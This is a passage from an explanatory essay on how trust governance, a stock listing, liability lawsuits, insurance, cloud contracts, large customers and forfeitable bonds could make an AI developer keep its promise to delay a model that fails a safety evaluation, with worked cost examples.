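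Even without that limit, replacing directors would probably take too long to stop a release planned for next week. The trust has more influence over who will judge the next model that fails an evaluation. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Its chair, Neil Shah, comes from global health, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* The board's safety and risk committee consists of the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official.

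### What a stock-market listing changes

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. According to TechTrenches, its prospectus warned that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and cost it revenue. *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reported that an earlier draft also said new models drive the company's revenue. Because Anthropic has told investors both things, it can delay a model with less risk that they will accuse it of hiding the cost.

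Investors can also sue a company for misleading them about a danger. In 2018 Google discovered that a flaw in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' data, but it kept telling investors that its risks had not materially changed. Its parent company, Alphabet, agreed in 2024 to pay $350 million to settle the resulting lawsuit. An AI developer could face a similar claim if it told investors that it followed its safety policy while concealing that it had overridden the policy.

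That threat makes an override harder to hide but doesn't forbid one, so a developer could release a failed model and tell investors exactly what it had done. The $350 million is also less than half of the $800 million that the developer in the close race would gain by breaking its promise if it faced no large fine. Alphabet didn't pay it until about six years after finding the flaw.

Public shareholders may dislike a delay, but at Anthropic they can't outvote the founders. Anthropic also warns in its prospectus that its decisions may conflict with its financial interests, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. Delaware law gives directors of a public benefit corporation wide discretion to balance profit against other interests, which makes it hard to sue them whether they delay a model or release it.

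Shareholders can still sell their shares if a company pauses after a failed evaluation. If the pause reduced the value of a $1 trillion company by 2%, its owners would lose $20 billion on paper. Many of those owners would be employees, and a lower share price would make it more expensive to hire and raise money. A stock market listing may therefore add more to the cost of complying through the share price than through shareholder votes. A pause could instead raise the share price if investors thought releasing the model would lead to an expensive accident.

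### Lawsuits after an accident

People harmed by a model can sue its developer for negligence, which roughly means failing to take reasonable care. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose, the American judge Learned Hand suggested that a company is careless if it skips a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it prevents multiplied by the chance of that harm. In the earlier example, a 1% chance of $500 billion in harm to everybody gave an expected harm of $5 billion, so a delay that removed this risk would be worth its $1.3 billion cost. The cost to society would be only $400 million, because the other $900 million was business that would move to a rival.

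A failed evaluation would help victims show that the developer knew about the danger. If the developer's framework called for a delay, victims could also argue that the company had considered delay a sensible precaution. American courts usually treat a company's breach of its own policy as evidence of negligence, but not as proof. Ford had crash tests showing that the fuel tank of its Pinto car was vulnerable in rear collisions. In 1978 a California jury ordered the company to pay a badly burned passenger $125 million in punitive damages, which the judge reduced to $3.5 million.

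A developer might be tempted to avoid tests that could later be used against it, but skipping a test that its rivals routinely run could also look careless.

Liability is weakest for the worst accidents. Victims would have to show that the model caused the harm, and the developer could blame the criminal who used it. A company also can't pay more than it has. Anthropic had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2026, according to Mowshowitz. If that were all it could pay, a 1% chance of causing $500 billion in harm would cost it an expected $1.3 billion, about a quarter of the $5 billion in expected harm.

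### Insurance can help or hurt

Ordinary insurance could make it cheaper for a developer to break its promise. In the example with a rival six months behind, reneging would cost the developer $600 million, including $200 million for its own share of the expected harm. If an insurer covered that whole share for a premium fixed in advance, reneging would cost only $400 million, the same as complying. If the policy excluded models released after a failed evaluation, the developer would again bear the $200 million.

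Higher premiums for failed models would probably be a weak deterrent. Suppose a developer could gain $800 million by releasing a model and wants $1 billion of cover, and the chance of a claim that large is 1% for a model that passed and 5% for one that failed. The insurer would need to charge about $40 million more for the failed model, which is small next to the developer's potential gain. Refusing to insure the model would be a stronger deterrent if large customers bought only from insured developers.

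In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. These apply to the technology in general, so passing a safety evaluation does not exempt a developer from them. No insurer is publicly known to base a frontier developer's premium on its evaluation results. Insurers have little evidence for setting such a premium, because no AI model has yet caused a catastrophe.

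### Cloud providers and large customers

A cloud provider could refuse to run a model that had failed a safety evaluation, and developers would find this hard to ignore because they need the provider's computers. But NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* notes that Anthropic's major cloud providers also compete with it. A provider might use a safety condition to hold back a rival's product, so someone else would have to judge the test. Microsoft and OpenAI set a precedent in October 2025, when they agreed that an independent panel of experts would check any claim by OpenAI to have built artificial general intelligence. Valuable rights between the two companies depended on such a claim.

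For now, cloud contracts make pausing more expensive. Anthropic owes about $450 billion over the next seven to ten years, mostly under agreements it can't cancel, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by Mowshowitz. That averages roughly $4 billion to $5 billion a month. Delaying one model wouldn't waste all of this spending, since customers would keep using the older ones, but a long halt in training could leave Anthropic paying for idle computers. A developer could ask for the right to postpone payments while it repairs a failed model. Providers would charge for that right, but it would lower the cost of complying after a failed evaluation.

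Large customers have some power even without special contracts. Two customers supplied nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, or about $1.1 billion, and neither had a long-term commitment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). If both threatened to leave because Anthropic overrode a failed evaluation, the company would have to take them seriously. But they might be just as ready to leave if a delay left a rival with the better model. A bank or hospital that could be sued over the model's mistakes has more reason to insist on a passed evaluation than a company that mainly wants faster software.

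### How large a bond would have to be

A developer could also post a bond that it forfeits if it releases a model that failed a safety evaluation. No leading developer is known to have posted such a bond. The developer would lose the money for breaking its promise, even if nobody was hurt, unlike the bond discussed earlier, which was forfeited after an accident.

In the close race, complying costs $1.3 billion and reneging costs $500 million without the large fine. A bond of $800 million would cover the difference if the developer were certain to forfeit it for reneging and never forfeited it otherwise. In practice, the size of the bond depends on who judges whether the model failed. To find the required bond, subtract the chance of forfeiting by mistake after complying from the chance of forfeiting after reneging, then divide $800 million by the result. The chances in this table are assumptions.

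| Who judges the evaluation | Chance of forfeiting after a breach | Chance of forfeiting by mistake | Bond required |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | 10% | 0% | $8 billion |
| An auditor the developer chooses and pays | 40% | 0% | $2 billion |
| An independent panel | 90% | 10% | $1 billion |

With an independent panel, the bond can be much smaller. But even an honest developer would lose an expected $100 million to the panel's mistakes each time it complied after a failed test, so it should be able to appeal. The panel would also need a pass mark set before the test, and should count a refusal to hand over the results as a failure. Otherwise the developer could keep its bond by changing the pass mark or hiding the results.

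The money a developer forfeits for a breach shouldn't go to a rival or to the panel that decides whether a breach occurred, since either would then gain from a finding of breach. It also shouldn't go to anyone who could agree to give most of it back, the weakness Schelling noticed in his example of a house buyer's bet. American courts often refuse to enforce contractual penalties far larger than the other side's likely loss. A developer could reduce that problem by paying the money into an irrevocable trust beforehand, with instructions to give it to a public fund if the panel found a breach.

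A large developer could afford this. Anthropic's riskier debt seemed to be trading at a yield of about 8.5%, according to Mowshowitz. If the company borrowed $1 billion at that rate and the trust earned 4%, the bond would cost it about $45 million a year.

The harder problem is that the gain from breaking the promise can grow after the developer posts the bond. If losing the close race would cost it $2 billion in customers instead of $900 million, the bond would have to be about $2.4 billion, even with an independent panel. The developer could agree to increase the bond as its revenue grows, but it would have to agree before its next model failed, because afterwards it would have a strong incentive to refuse.
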